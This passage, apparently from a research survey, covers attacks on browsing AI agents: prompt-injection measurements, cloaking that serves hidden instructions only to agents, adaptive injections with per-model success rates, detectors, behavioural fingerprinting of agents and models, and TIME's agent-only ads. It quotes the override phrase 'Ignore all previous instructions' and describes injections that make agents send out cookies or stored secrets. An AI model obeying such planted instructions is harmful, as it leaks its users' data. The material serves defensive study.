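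Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of Common Crawl, in which Gemini classified the phrase matches and people checked the results. The search found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts at promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page sent AI readers to an endless stream of text. A few injections tried to steal data or delete a user's files, but Google considered them unsophisticated. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the number of cases, so the increase may start from a very small base. It also does not test whether the attacks worked.

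### Why a scan under one identity misses cloaking

Both surveys used copies of pages that sites had served to Common Crawl's crawler. They would therefore count a site as clean if it sent that crawler a harmless page and reserved a malicious one for browsing agents. Any injection in the archived copies was shown to a conventional crawler, so it was not reserved for browsing agents. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect agent-targeted cloaking.

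In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues reloaded pages with an automated browser, and 1,583 of the 4,608 injections they had found in HTML elements were gone. The sites could have removed them since October or served the automated browser something different, so the researchers reloaded the pages in a browser with a visible window and checked them by hand.

Scanning under an agent's identity would reach pages reserved for agents, but would not show what other visitors received. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, came close to such a scan by collecting pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept 32,187 injections, some of which may have come from versions of pages shown only to agents. They created the clean pages for comparison themselves instead of fetching the original addresses as a person would. Their data shows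 that injections reach agents in everyday use, but not whether people received the same text.

### Adapting an injection to the agent

Chen and colleagues also tested what an attacker could gain by tailoring an injection. They ran agents based on seven models on 1,024 tasks, first with the injections as they had found them. When an attack failed, a program examined the agent's response and rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. These are the results for five of the models:

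| Model | Original injection succeeded | Adapted injection succeeded | Adapted, attacks requiring a state change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The last column covers attacks that had to change something in an application, rather than only the agent's answer.

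An attacker could prepare injections for several models and use fingerprinting to choose between them, but this experiment doesn't measure how much identifying the model would help. Chen and colleagues do not report whether an injection adapted to one model also worked on the others. If it did, the attacker would only need to know that the visitor was an agent. The program also adapted each injection to a known task, but a real site usually has to guess what the user asked for.

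### Detectors that read the page before the model

A content detector scans a page after the agent receives it and before the model reads it. It therefore examines the version the site served to the agent, even if nobody else can obtain that version. By then the site has already classified the visitor, so the detector can stop an attack but not the fingerprinting.

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, trained such a detector on 11,039 HTML pages and tested it on 3,680 others. They built the pages from anonymised website text and added harmless elements that resembled attacks, so the detector could not succeed by flagging every suspicious phrase. The dataset description, *BrowseSafe-Bench* (2025), gives a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 84.1%, so the detector missed about one attack in six. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*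 reports a "detection rate" of 91%, which probably also counts harmless pages correctly let through.

Tech Defused reports that Perplexity runs BrowseSafe on the raw output of web tools before its agent can use that output. Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the detector the full HTML because the detector may perform worse on extracted text.

Chen and colleagues trained a newer detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs of pages that differed only in the injection. The training procedure minimises this quantity for each pair:

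L = ½ × [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × Softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))

x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy, and f is the detector's score. BCE is a standard penalty for classifying a page wrongly. The last term is a second penalty, weighted by λ, that becomes small once the attacked page scores higher than its copy by more than a margin m. If both pages contain a "Verify your account" button, the detector can't use the button to score one higher than the other, so it has to learn from the injection.

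BrowseSafe-Guard outperformed general-purpose models, but its accuracy depended on how it received the page:

| Detector and input | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | 0.983 | 1.35% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | 0.933 | 7.40% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, accessibility tree | 0.930 | 5.77% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, screenshot | 0.933 | 6.08% |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | 0.916 | 14.32% |
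| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | 0.865 | 4.03% |

Half the test pages contained injections. If only 5 pages in 1,000 did, about 27% of BrowseSafe-Guard's alarms on HTML would be correct.

The pages Chen and colleagues collected suggest that false alarms are common in practice. The researchers gathered about 603,000 pages that the deployed agent's existing classifier had flagged, along with others that matched text patterns. After removing duplicates, they had three language models review 1,092,957 pages, and the models confirmed injections on only 58,036. Even if the classifier had flagged every confirmed page, only about one in ten of its alarms would have been correct by the models' judgment.

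A separate detector is still useful because a model may follow an injection that it can detect. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged it when asked only to classify the page.

BrowseSafe-Guard might catch a page like Zychlinski's because its training data includes fake verification requests. SPLX's altered résumé contained no instructions for a prompt-injection detector to find. Vardanyan argues that detection makes attacks less likely to succeed but does not eliminate any type of attack. Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI also expected some attacks on browsers such as Atlas to persist.

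### Zychlinski's attack in an agent-side log

An operator who saves pages, model inputs, tool calls and network requests would record much of the attack in Zychlinski's product-summary example:

| Step | What the log would contain | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| User asks for a summary | The task | Nothing relevant |
| Agent visits the site | The address and request | Nothing relevant |
| Site classifies the agent and selects a page | The page received and, with instrumentation, any script tests | The server's checks, its decision and the harmless version |
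| Model reads the hidden instruction | The text, if the log includes the page source or model input | The text, if the log includes only screenshots |
| Agent sends out browser data | The tool calls and the outgoing request | What the attacker does with the data |
| Agent returns a plausible summary | The summary | Any obvious sign of the attack in the summary |

The strongest evidence would be the hidden instruction followed by a request that sends cookies to an unrelated server. A phrase signature could catch an instruction that begins with "Ignore all previous instructions", as Zychlinski's example does. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95% of their injections, so a short list of phrases would catch most injections of this familiar kind. The templates probably cover a smaller share of all injections, because Khodayari and colleagues found theirs by searching for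 known phrases.

The documentation test would be harder to catch with these rules because its page did not need to tell the agent to ignore its task, and the key would go to the same site the user wanted to read. The log would still contain the command that read the secret if the operator recorded the agent's terminal as well as its browser. A rule that flags any attempt to send a stored secret to a website could catch this attack without recognising the page.

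None of this evidence would show that the site served the page only to agents, because the log would look the same if every visitor had received the injection. In the résumé test, the log would contain a believable résumé and a reasonable ranking, with no sign of an attack. The operator could discover the change only by obtaining the version served to people.

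## Identifying agents from ordinary clicks, typing and timing, 2026

A site can recognise an agent from how it clicks, types and scrolls, without testing its browser or asking it a question. Any agent has to take these actions to finish a task, and a script on the page can record how it does so. Two studies from May 2026 measured how well agents can be identified this way. FP-Agent, by Wang and colleagues, identifies the agent product, such as Comet or Claude for Chrome. *Known By Their Actions*, by Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, identifies the language model that chooses the actions. Neither method needs an odd page element like the probes described earlier, so the operator has less to look for in the log.

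### FP-Agent: seven products and 56 people

Wang and colleagues studied seven agents. Five run on the user's computer: OpenAI's Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. The other two, ChatGPT Agent and Meta's Manus, run in the cloud. Each agent made 1,000 visits to the researchers' honey website, divided equally among three tasks:

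- **Flight booking:** complete a form of several pages with text fields, a date picker, menus and switches.
- **Shopping:** search for keyboards, filter for prices under $50 and add the first three results to the cart.
- **Forum:** read a discussion and post a summary as a reply. The prompt told the agents to type the reply and not to paste it.

Where possible, the local agents ran on a MacBook, a Windows laptop and a Linux desktop. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers. The dataset has 546 human runs, slightly more than that design would produce.

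Wang and colleagues computed 418 features of the browser and 50 of the visitor's behaviour from each run. Of the behavioural features, 24 cover the mouse, 16 typing and 10 scrolling. They include whether the visitor pasted anything, how long keys stayed down and how sharply the pointer's path curved. The classifier was XGBoost, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers trained it on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest.

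| Features | F1, agents only | F1, agents and people |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.797 | 0.822 |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Browser features did worse largely because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome had identical browser fingerprints on the MacBook. Atlas ran only on macOS, so the fingerprint belonged to Atlas more often than to either of the others, and the classifier labelled all three as Atlas. The fingerprint mostly described the computer. Skyvern was an exception among the local agents because it replaced some of the computer's true values, such as by reporting a New York time zone on a computer set to Los Angeles time.

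### How the agents typed, clicked and scrolled

Typing separated the products most clearly. The table gives the average time each visitor held a key down and the average gap before the next key. The last column uses these averages to estimate how long typing "wired headphones" would take (16 holds and 15 gaps).

| Visitor | How it entered text | Key held | Gap | "wired headphones" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
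| Atlas | Triggered a paste event | None | None | At once |
| Comet | Triggered a paste event | None on macOS | None | At once |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pressed Ctrl+V | 66.6 ms | None | At once |
| Claude for Chrome | Set the field's value directly | None | None | At once |
| Claude for Chrome, told to type | Keystrokes | 0.9 ms | 0.6 ms | 0.02 s |
| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 10.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 0.24 s |
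| Skyvern | Keystrokes for short texts | 11.3 ms | 9.5 ms | 0.32 s |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 52.9 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.87 s |
| People | Keystrokes | 97.5 ms | 120.4 ms | 3.4 s |

People's timings varied far more than any agent's, and people often pressed the next key before releasing the last. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted with the Windows and Linux shortcut.

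The code of the two open-source agents explains some of these patterns. When a text is longer than 20 characters, Skyvern inserts everything before the last 20 directly, then types the last 20 with 10-millisecond gaps. On the site, a long reply would appear almost complete, followed by exactly 20 keystrokes. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 milliseconds and a hold of 1 millisecond, but the website recorded a gap of about 5 and a hold of about 10. Wang and colleagues think the browser held some events back and then processed them in bursts. So an operator can't tell from the harness's settings exactly what a site will record.

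Some agents also had habits when filling in forms. Browser Use cleared each text field before typing, so it produced about twice as many change events on the flight form as the other agents did. Skyvern sometimes typed text, deleted it all and then typed the same thing in different words.

None of the agents moved the pointer continuously. Each click began with a single movement event at the target, followed immediately by the press and release, so the pointer seemed to jump there instead of leaving a trail of positions as a person's does.

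Scrolling varied with how the agent read the page. Skyvern and Manus tended to jump straight to an element, which suggests they had already located it from the page's structure. Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down in several steps, as an agent working from screenshots would have to. Browser Use did both. People generally scrolled further and for longer than the agents, except for ChatGPT Agent, which exceeded people on both measures.

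### New tasks and early decisions

Wang and colleagues then trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third:

| Task left out of training | F1, behaviour | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.800 | 0.932 |
| Flight booking | 0.630 | 0.968 |
| Shopping | 0.743 | 0.971 |

The behavioural score fell because each task calls for different actions. A classifier trained on the shopping and forum tasks has no examples of an agent filling in a long form. The prompt can also change how an agent enters text. Claude for Chrome normally filled fields without pressing a key, but it was the only agent that switched methods, using keystrokes when the forum prompt asked for typing.

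The agents used the same computers and cloud services for every task, so a classifier given browser features could recognise a familiar machine even when the task was new. Adding those features may therefore only seem to solve the problem. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) used the same dataset to test a classifier that relied only on the browser environment. Its score fell from 0.980 to 0.618, where 0.5 is chance, when they tested it on devices absent from training.

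A site that wants to change its content during a visit also needs to identify the agent early. Wang and colleagues cut the records off at different times after the first action. The classifier reached its full accuracy after about one minute with both kinds of features, and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. Most agents finished their task before then, so an attacker relying only on behaviour would often have to act on a less certain identification.

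### The comparison with Cloudflare

Wang and colleagues also put their website behind Cloudflare and turned on two controls from its free plan, AI Crawl Control and Block AI Bots. Only Manus failed to complete the tasks. Cloudflare listed Manus as a verified bot, so the controls probably blocked an agent that had identified itself.

Cloudflare also blocked some requests from ClaudeBot, Perplexity-User and ChatGPT-User. The ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User requests came from the companies' own servers, while the agents kept working in the user's browser. ChatGPT Agent, which runs in the cloud, also completed its tasks.

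FP-Agent recognised all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's free controls favours it because its classifier had been trained on hundreds of labelled visits by each agent to the same website. The free controls mainly target crawlers and assistants that declare themselves, and Wang and colleagues' result shows that a site owner who turns them on will still admit most browsing agents. The result is little evidence of how well Cloudflare can detect agents at its best, because the study did not test its paid bot management.

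### Known By Their Actions: identifying the model

Lugoloobi and colleagues start from a site that already knows its visitor is an agent and uses passive fingerprinting to find out which model is behind it. *Known By Their Actions* defines the record of a visit, or trace, as

τ = {(sₜ, uₜ, Δtₜ)}, for t = 1 to T

Here sₜ is the screenshot the agent observes at step t, uₜ is the action it takes, Δtₜ is the time between consecutive actions, and T is the number of steps. The classifier f predicts the model, m̂ = f(τ). In practice, its input is 41 numbers computed from browser events and their times, without the screenshots or the model's text.

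A constructed visit to the headphone shop shows how this works. The agent searches for "mic" and opens a product:

| Event | Time | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 s | Click on the search field |
| 2 | 7.0 s | Key "m" |
| 3 | 7.1 s | Key "i" |
| 4 | 7.2 s | Key "c" |
| 5 | 7.3 s | Key Enter |
| 6 | 12.3 s | Scroll |
| 7 | 16.3 s | Click on a product link |

The six gaps last 4.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 5.0 and 4.0 seconds. The model makes its decisions during the long gaps, and the harness sets the short gaps between keys. The mean gap is 2.2 seconds and the standard deviation is 2.1 seconds. The time to the first action is 3.0 seconds. One key in four is a control key such as Enter, a ratio of 0.25, and one click in two is on a link, a ratio of 0.5. Other features describe how far the agent scrolls, where on the screen it clicks, how often it goes back and whether it slows down later in the visit.

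The study covered 14 models that can read screenshots: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, two Gemini models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, and nine open models from the Qwen, GLM, Gemma and UI-TARS families. All of them used Midscene.js, a harness that gives the model only screenshots and carries out its actions through Playwright. Each model attempted 1,050 tasks, for a total of 14,700 visits. Two task sets consisted of questions that required reading several Wikipedia pages, and the other two involved finding a suitable product on Amazon. Half the tasks were used for training and a quarter for the final test.

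XGBoost again performed best of five types of classifier. The macro F1 in the table is the average of the 14 models' separate F1 scores:

| Task set | Website | Macro F1 | Hardest model to identify | Easiest model to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Wikipedia | 0.79 | Qwen3.5-9B, 0.64 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.96 |
| FRAMES | Wikipedia | 0.75 | Gemini 3 Flash, 0.53 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.97 |
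| WebShop | Amazon | 0.74 | GLM-4.6V-Flash, 0.45 | Seed-2.0-Lite, 0.93 |
| DeepShop | Amazon | 0.73 | Gemma-4-26B, 0.58 | Qwen3.5-27B, 0.88 |

Random guessing would score about 0.07. The "up to 96% F1" in the paper's summary is the score for one model on one task set. A site that applied this classifier to all 14 models would do considerably worse. The scores for individual models are also uncertain, because each is based on 75 test visits, or 38 for DeepShop.

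Lugoloobi and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's accuracy on FRAMES and how easily they could identify it (r = 0.14), which suggests that the classifier does not merely separate capable models from weak ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions correctly and had an F1 of 0.69, while UI-TARS answered under 3% correctly and had an F1 of 0.90. Failure itself may still have helped identify UI-TARS, which completed only 10 of the 75 questions within its 40 turns and so left long, unfinished visits.

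The classifier also needed a fairly long visit. Macro F1, averaged over the four task sets, was 0.27 after 10 events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100, compared with 0.75 for complete visits. Each keystroke counts as an event, so typing "wired headphones" produces 16, but a short purchase might still end before the site could identify the model with much confidence.

### Changing the harness, the prompt and the timing

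Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the test under several kinds of change. Except when they changed the website, they compared a classifier that had not encountered the change with one that had. The number of candidate models differs between tests, so the rows are not directly comparable:

| What changed | Models | Macro F1, no change | Change absent from training | Change included in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
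| Harness, on Wikipedia | 6 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.10 | 0.75–0.78 |
| Harness, on Amazon | 6 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.16–0.21 | 0.74–0.81 |
| Prompt, on Amazon | 4 | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Task set, on Wikipedia | 14 | 0.75–0.79 | 0.41–0.50 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Task set, on Amazon | 14 | 0.73–0.74 | 0.53–0.56 | 0.71–0.79 |
| Website | 14 | 0.71–0.81 | 0.26–0.30 | Not tested |

The second harness was Browser Use, which gives the model text from the page as well as screenshots. A classifier trained on one harness did about as well as chance (0.17) on the other. Training on visits from both harnesses restored most of the accuracy. This does not show that the classifier would work on other harnesses, because the researchers tested it only on those two.

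A new prompt told the models to start with one short search, look at results in order, avoid going back and stop after choosing the best product. This more than halved the score of a classifier trained on the original prompt. When the classifier was retrained only on visits with the new prompt, it scored 0.96, slightly higher than before the prompt changed. The models evidently still behaved differently from one another, but in ways the first classifier had not learned.

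**Random delays.** The researchers also added random delays between actions. Without them, the classifier relied most on timing, such as how much the gaps between actions varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. Its score fell sharply as the maximum delay grew, but training on delayed visits recovered most of the loss. The retrained classifier gave more weight to what the agent did, including where it clicked and what share of its key presses were control keys.

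Timing might identify a company's servers instead of its model, so the researchers ran three open models on two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. A classifier trained on traces from one program still scored 0.83–0.84 on traces from the other. This test was easier than the rest because it had only three candidate models, and the study did not vary the hardware or the servers' location. It also did not test busy periods, when a popular commercial model may slow down, which could affect the timing features.

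Retraining is quick once the fingerprinter has labelled visits. Fitting the classifier for all 14 models took about three seconds, and under a third of the training visits were enough for nearly full accuracy. Collecting the visits took about three days and cost $2,890 in charges for the commercial models. A fingerprinter can generate labelled visits with any openly available agent, so a delay built into a popular product would offer its users little lasting protection. An organisation with a private harness and prompt is better protected, because outsiders can't easily produce labelled examples of its agent.

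The classifier was much weaker at detecting models left out of its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues removed one model at a time from training and measured how well the classifier could tell its visits from those of the known models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite, among the easiest to identify when included in training, scored 0.38 to 0.47 on three of the four task sets because its visits looked more like those of known models than some known models' own visits did.

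### Product and model are different targets

Wang and colleagues compared complete products, each with its own harness. Much of the difference between them comes from code that does not depend on the model. Skyvern, for example, types the last 20 characters of a long text whichever model wrote it. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' main experiment, every model used the same harness, so the agents differed only in their models' choices and speed.

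A separate experiment supports this explanation. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, and compared them with people's mouse movements and simulated bots. They could detect every agent session even without the features designed to capture the rhythm they had expected to reveal an agent, in which it pauses to think and then acts in a burst. The number of mouse movements per second and the variation in how long clicks lasted were enough, and both depend on how Playwright produces events.

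This study used only one agent and one automation framework, and its human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who neither typed nor scrolled. The result held when Choudhary and colleagues kept only the mouse features found in both the human and agent data. But the human and agent recordings came from different sources, so the rate of mouse events may partly reflect how the recordings were made.

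Recognising an agent as Browser Use does not reveal its model, because users can choose among many. A model classifier is nearly useless until the attacker knows the harness and has trained the classifier on it. An attacker who wanted to identify both would have to identify the harness first, then apply a model classifier trained on it. Neither study tested the two steps together.

An attacker who knows only the product may be able to exploit its harness, for example with text that reaches only agents that read the page's structure. Knowing the model could help the attacker choose an injection. Lugoloobi and colleagues also suggest that a site could serve a particular model confusing pages that make it reason at length and run up its user's bill. They did not test either attack.

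### Why near-perfect scores may not hold on the open web

FP-Agent's classifier uses a closed list of labels, made up of seven agents and "human", so it will give one of those labels to any agent outside the list. An open list adds the label "unknown", but the results for removed models show how unreliable that label can be. Fayolle and colleagues also used a closed list when they obtained the 99.3% from technical properties.

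Identification also gets harder as the number of candidate models grows. Lugoloobi and colleagues' classifier scored about 0.97 on the first Wikipedia task set and 0.96 on WebShop with two candidates, but 0.78 and 0.74 with 14. A public website receives visits from many more combinations of model, harness, version and prompt than any of these experiments included.

The number of human runs in the test matters just as much. The test used about 109, a fifth of FP-Agent's 546. Even if the classifier mistook none of them for an agent, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2.7%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 visitors, 100 of them using agents, would flag all 100 agents and 267 people, so only 27% of its alarms would be correct. The real rate may be far lower, but 109 runs are too few to show it. The runs also come from at most 56 students at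 one university. The paper does not report keeping each student's runs together when dividing the data, so the classifier may have trained on other runs by the same students it was tested on.

People who navigate by keyboard, paste passwords from a manager or use assistive software could be especially easy to mistake for agents, because some of their actions lack the usual keystrokes or pointer movements. None of these studies tested such groups.

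The attacker in Zychlinski's design can accept missing many agents but wants to avoid showing the malicious page to a person. The relevant figure is therefore the share of agents the site recognises while mistaking almost no people for agents, on computers and tasks that were not in its training data. Average F1 does not measure this, and neither main study reports it.

### What the operator could notice

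Lugoloobi and colleagues write that a visiting agent has "no direct signal that it is being identified". That is true of the model, which receives an ordinary page and takes ordinary actions. An operator with an instrumented browser could notice more, because a script using this method has to register listeners, which are requests for the browser to notify it of events, and send what it records out of the page.

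No study has tested a detector for these marks. What follows is an inference from how the researchers describe their own recording code:

| Study | How the script obtained events | How the events left the page | Expected mark in the agent-side log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Listeners in the website's own script | POST requests to the website's server | Listener calls and requests containing events |
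| Kang and colleagues | Listeners in the website's own script | `sendBeacon`, mostly when the visitor left | Listener calls and a late request |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Listeners in a script that the harness added | The browser's debugging connection | Listener calls only |

A POST request carries data to a server in its body. `sendBeacon` is a browser function that sends a small amount of data in the background, even as the page closes. An operator who stops logging at that moment could miss the only transmission. Kang and colleagues also sent a batch early if it exceeded 5,000 events.

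Lugoloobi and colleagues passed events to their own program through the browser, so their recorder sent nothing to Wikipedia or Amazon. A hostile site would not control the visitor's browser and would have to send the events over the network, as the other two recorders did. Their experiment shows what such a record reveals about the model, but its log would lack this network traffic, which is the most useful sign of a real attack.

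Here is a constructed log of the headphone purchase, from a browser that records calls to `addEventListener` and `sendBeacon`:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | stats.example/r.js | Listens on the whole page for clicks, keys, pointer movement, scrolling and pasting |
| 0.6 s | shop.example/suggest.js | Listens for keys in the search field |
| 4.0 s | Harness | Clicks the search field at x = 405, y = 157 |
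| 7.0 s | Harness | Types "wired headphones" |
| 7.4 s | shop.example/suggest.js | Sends "wired headphones" to the shop |
| 31.0 s | stats.example/r.js | Calls `sendBeacon` with a list that includes 405, 157 and 16 key times |

A simple signature could match any script that listens across the whole page for at least three kinds of action and sends out data that match what the agent did. The script r.js meets both conditions. The script suggest.js sends the typed text, which it needs to offer suggestions, but it does not match the signature because it listens only to the search field.

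The operator can check the second condition more easily because the harness logs the exact position of each click and the exact text typed. Searching outgoing data for those values would reveal many recorders without a list of known scripts. Encryption would defeat the search, but the operator could visit the same page twice, once with 20 actions and once with 200, and compare how much data leaves. A recorder that keeps every event should send much more data on the second visit, though one that sends only a few averages would not.

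The first condition alone would raise many false alarms, because React, a popular library for building web pages, registers listeners for most types of event whether or not the page uses them. Even a script that meets both conditions may belong to a fraud check or to a session-replay service, which shops use to watch how customers move through a page. A match shows only that the site could have identified the agent from its behaviour.

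Timing also limits what the operator can do with a match. The listener calls appear before the agent's first action, when it can still leave the page, but they are weaker evidence than the transmission, which the operator sees only after the site has the record.

Some identification methods would leave no trace in the page or the browser. A server can time requests for pages and search results without any script, and an observer on the network can do something similar without controlling a website. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, identified 50 specialised AI agents from the size and timing of encrypted traffic between users and the agents' services. The F1 was 0.866 when all the traffic came from those 50 agents, and the median score stayed above 0.80 when they added traffic from unfamiliar agents. Their method only copies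 traffic as it passes, so it would leave no trace in either place.

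## Comparing what agents and browsers are served, 2005 to 2026

An operator can also look for the effect of fingerprinting without recognising the technique, by requesting the same address as the agent and as an ordinary browser and comparing the two pages. This can expose a change like SPLX's altered résumé even if the site identified the agent entirely on its own server.

The method cannot detect fingerprinting by sites that treat all visitors alike. It also needs a way to discount unrelated differences, because headlines, advertisements and product lists change from one visit to the next.

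### Cloaking against search engines and security crawlers

Search engines dealt with cloaking long before AI agents did. A spammer would send the search engine's crawler a harmless page full of popular search terms, so that the page ranked well, and send a scam to the people who clicked on the result.

Wu and Davison (2005), in *Cloaking and Redirection*, downloaded 250,000 pages four times each, twice identifying themselves as a browser and twice as Googlebot. They marked a page as a candidate for cloaking if the browser's copy differed from a crawler's copy by more words than the two crawler copies differed from each other. The comparison between crawler copies allowed for ordinary changes to the page. The rule marked 23,475 pages, and from a sample checked by hand they estimated that about 3% of the 250,000 used cloaking. Requiring a margin of more than 40 words gave a precision of 58%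 and a recall of 67%.

The browser and crawler requests for those pages came from different networks, so some sites may have reacted to the network address rather than the name the client gave. For a second set of 47,170 pages, taken from the top results for popular searches, Wu and Davison used a single network and estimated that 9% were cloaked. They examined 100 of the cloaked pages and judged that 33 tried to manipulate rankings and 35 differed for acceptable reasons, such as leaving out advertisements. They could not decide about the other 32. A difference between two copies therefore does not establish a hostile purpose.

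By 2016, cloaking relied on more than the name a visitor's software gave. *Cloak of Visibility* (Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, 2016) studied sites that used browser, network and contextual cues to pick out real people. *Cloaker Catcher* (Duan, Wang and Lee, 2017) noted that existing methods could not detect cloaking based on IP addresses, and moved the comparison to the user's side.

Phishing sites use cloaking to hide from the crawlers that build browsers' lists of dangerous pages. *CrawlPhish* (2021) found sites that do this with code that runs in the visitor's browser. In *PhishPrint*, Acharya and Vadrevu (2021) tested how easily a phishing site could recognise the crawlers. They created 18,532 addresses with harmless content and reported each one as phishing to one of 23 security crawlers, so they knew which crawler had caused the visits that followed. Some crawlers gave inconsistent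 information, such as Windows in one place and Linux in another. Many came from networks that people rarely use, and the crawlers as a group had few distinct browser fingerprints.

Acharya and Vadrevu then built 20 phishing pages that used these weaknesses to hide from the crawlers. Although they reported the pages aggressively, 18 stayed off the blocklists indefinitely, whereas a phishing page without cloaking lasted about three hours.

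The same weakness could defeat a search for agent-targeted cloaking. If a site detects that the comparison browser is automated, it may send that browser the page meant for agents, and the two copies will match. *PhishParrot* (2025) addresses the equivalent problem in phishing by using a language model to choose browser and network settings for the crawler that resemble those of the victims a site is probably targeting.

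### Why agents remove the witness

In search and phishing cloaking, the harmful page has to reach a person. Someone who clicks a search result and lands on a scam can report it, and an investigator can compare that page with the crawler's copy.

With agent-targeted cloaking, the agent reads the harmful page and the user receives only an answer. If the user opens the same address to check, the site sends the ordinary page, and the user may conclude that the agent made a mistake. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) call this the loss of a witness in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, and they built the measurement system PARALLAX to obtain both versions. A commercial case from the summer of 2026 shows such a difference and how a simple comparison can mislead.

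### TIME's advertisements for AI systems

In July 2026, TIME magazine began serving AI systems advertisements that its human readers do not receive. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* reports that the advertising company Mobian converts TIME's pages into Markdown, a plain-text format with simple formatting marks. Mobian also produces the advertisements, which are written as questions and answers about a brand and labelled as sponsored content. Ally Bank and the Project Management Institute were among the first buyers. Mobian asks AI search engines the same questions over time to measure how they describe the brand.

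Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, compared the versions by hand. Schmalbach, a software developer, requested one health article repeatedly from the same machine and changed only the user-agent string:

| Name in the request | Response |
|---|---|
| Chrome, Safari, Googlebot | Web page of about 303,000 bytes |
| ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot, OAI-SearchBot | Markdown page of 13,409 bytes |
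| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Refusal (error 406) |

The article had no advertisement in either version, but the Markdown copy of the list "Best Inventions of 2025" contained a long set of questions and answers about Ally Bank. The page served to people did not mention the bank.

Schmalbach concluded from the refusals that TIME decided bot by bot which ones to admit. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, had reached a similar conclusion using curl, but then repeated the requests in Python under the same bot names, and GPTBot and ChatGPT-User received Markdown and advertisements. Lane thinks that the bot-detection service in front of TIME's site had rejected the curl requests because they claimed to come from an AI bot but had curl's TLS handshake, so the first test had not measured TIME's policy. Schmalbach does not name the tool used, but got identical refusals, which probably had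 the same cause.

Lane found advertisements on about a quarter of the Markdown pages, where they made up 41–70% of the text by size and came before the article. Pages from the site match this description. In the Markdown copy of a press release that TIME (2026) published in late August, the Ally text appears between the headline and the first paragraph. On the page for the TIME100 Next list, TIME marks the block with a hidden comment containing `sponsored="true"` and the campaign's name. MarTech's *Time's AI-only ads may be marketing's next frontier* reports that The Register repeated the test and got the same result.

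According to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026), TIME lets in about 70 AI agents. Perplexity, which licenses TIME's articles, called TIME's advertisements for bots deceptive. Mark Howard, TIME's chief operating officer, defended the format as "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information.

The label supports Howard's position, at least for a system that reads the whole page. But Lane points out that many AI systems split pages into pieces before storing them. The label appears only at the top of a long advertisement, so a piece from the middle could look like TIME's own reporting. None of these tests checked whether the text reached an AI system's answers, and Digiday says it is unclear whether models treat advertisements differently from articles. The comparison therefore shows that TIME serves different content,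 but not that the advertisements have misled anyone.

### How PARALLAX pairs its requests

Lane's first test went wrong because the name in the request did not match the TLS handshake. PARALLAX avoids this by sending every request in its main test with Chrome's TLS and HTTP/2 fingerprint.

It compares Chrome with 15 other identities. Eight are AI systems, including ChatGPT-User, Claude-User and Perplexity-User, which fetch a page when someone asks an AI assistant about it. The others are Googlebot, Bingbot, Firefox, headless Chrome, a Python download library, an invented research bot, and a version of Chrome that requests Markdown. All but the last differ from the Chrome reference only in the user-agent string.

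For each page, PARALLAX makes 18 requests over about a minute. The first and last use Chrome, and the copies they return show how much the page changes by itself. In between, PARALLAX makes one request with each of the 15 identities, in random order, and a third Chrome request at a random point. It analyses this third Chrome copy as if it had come from an agent, to test for false alarms.

### The displacement formula

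PARALLAX first extracts the main text of each copy and lists every run of five consecutive words. The difference between copies A and B is

δ(A, B) = 1 − (phrases in both copies ÷ phrases in either copy)
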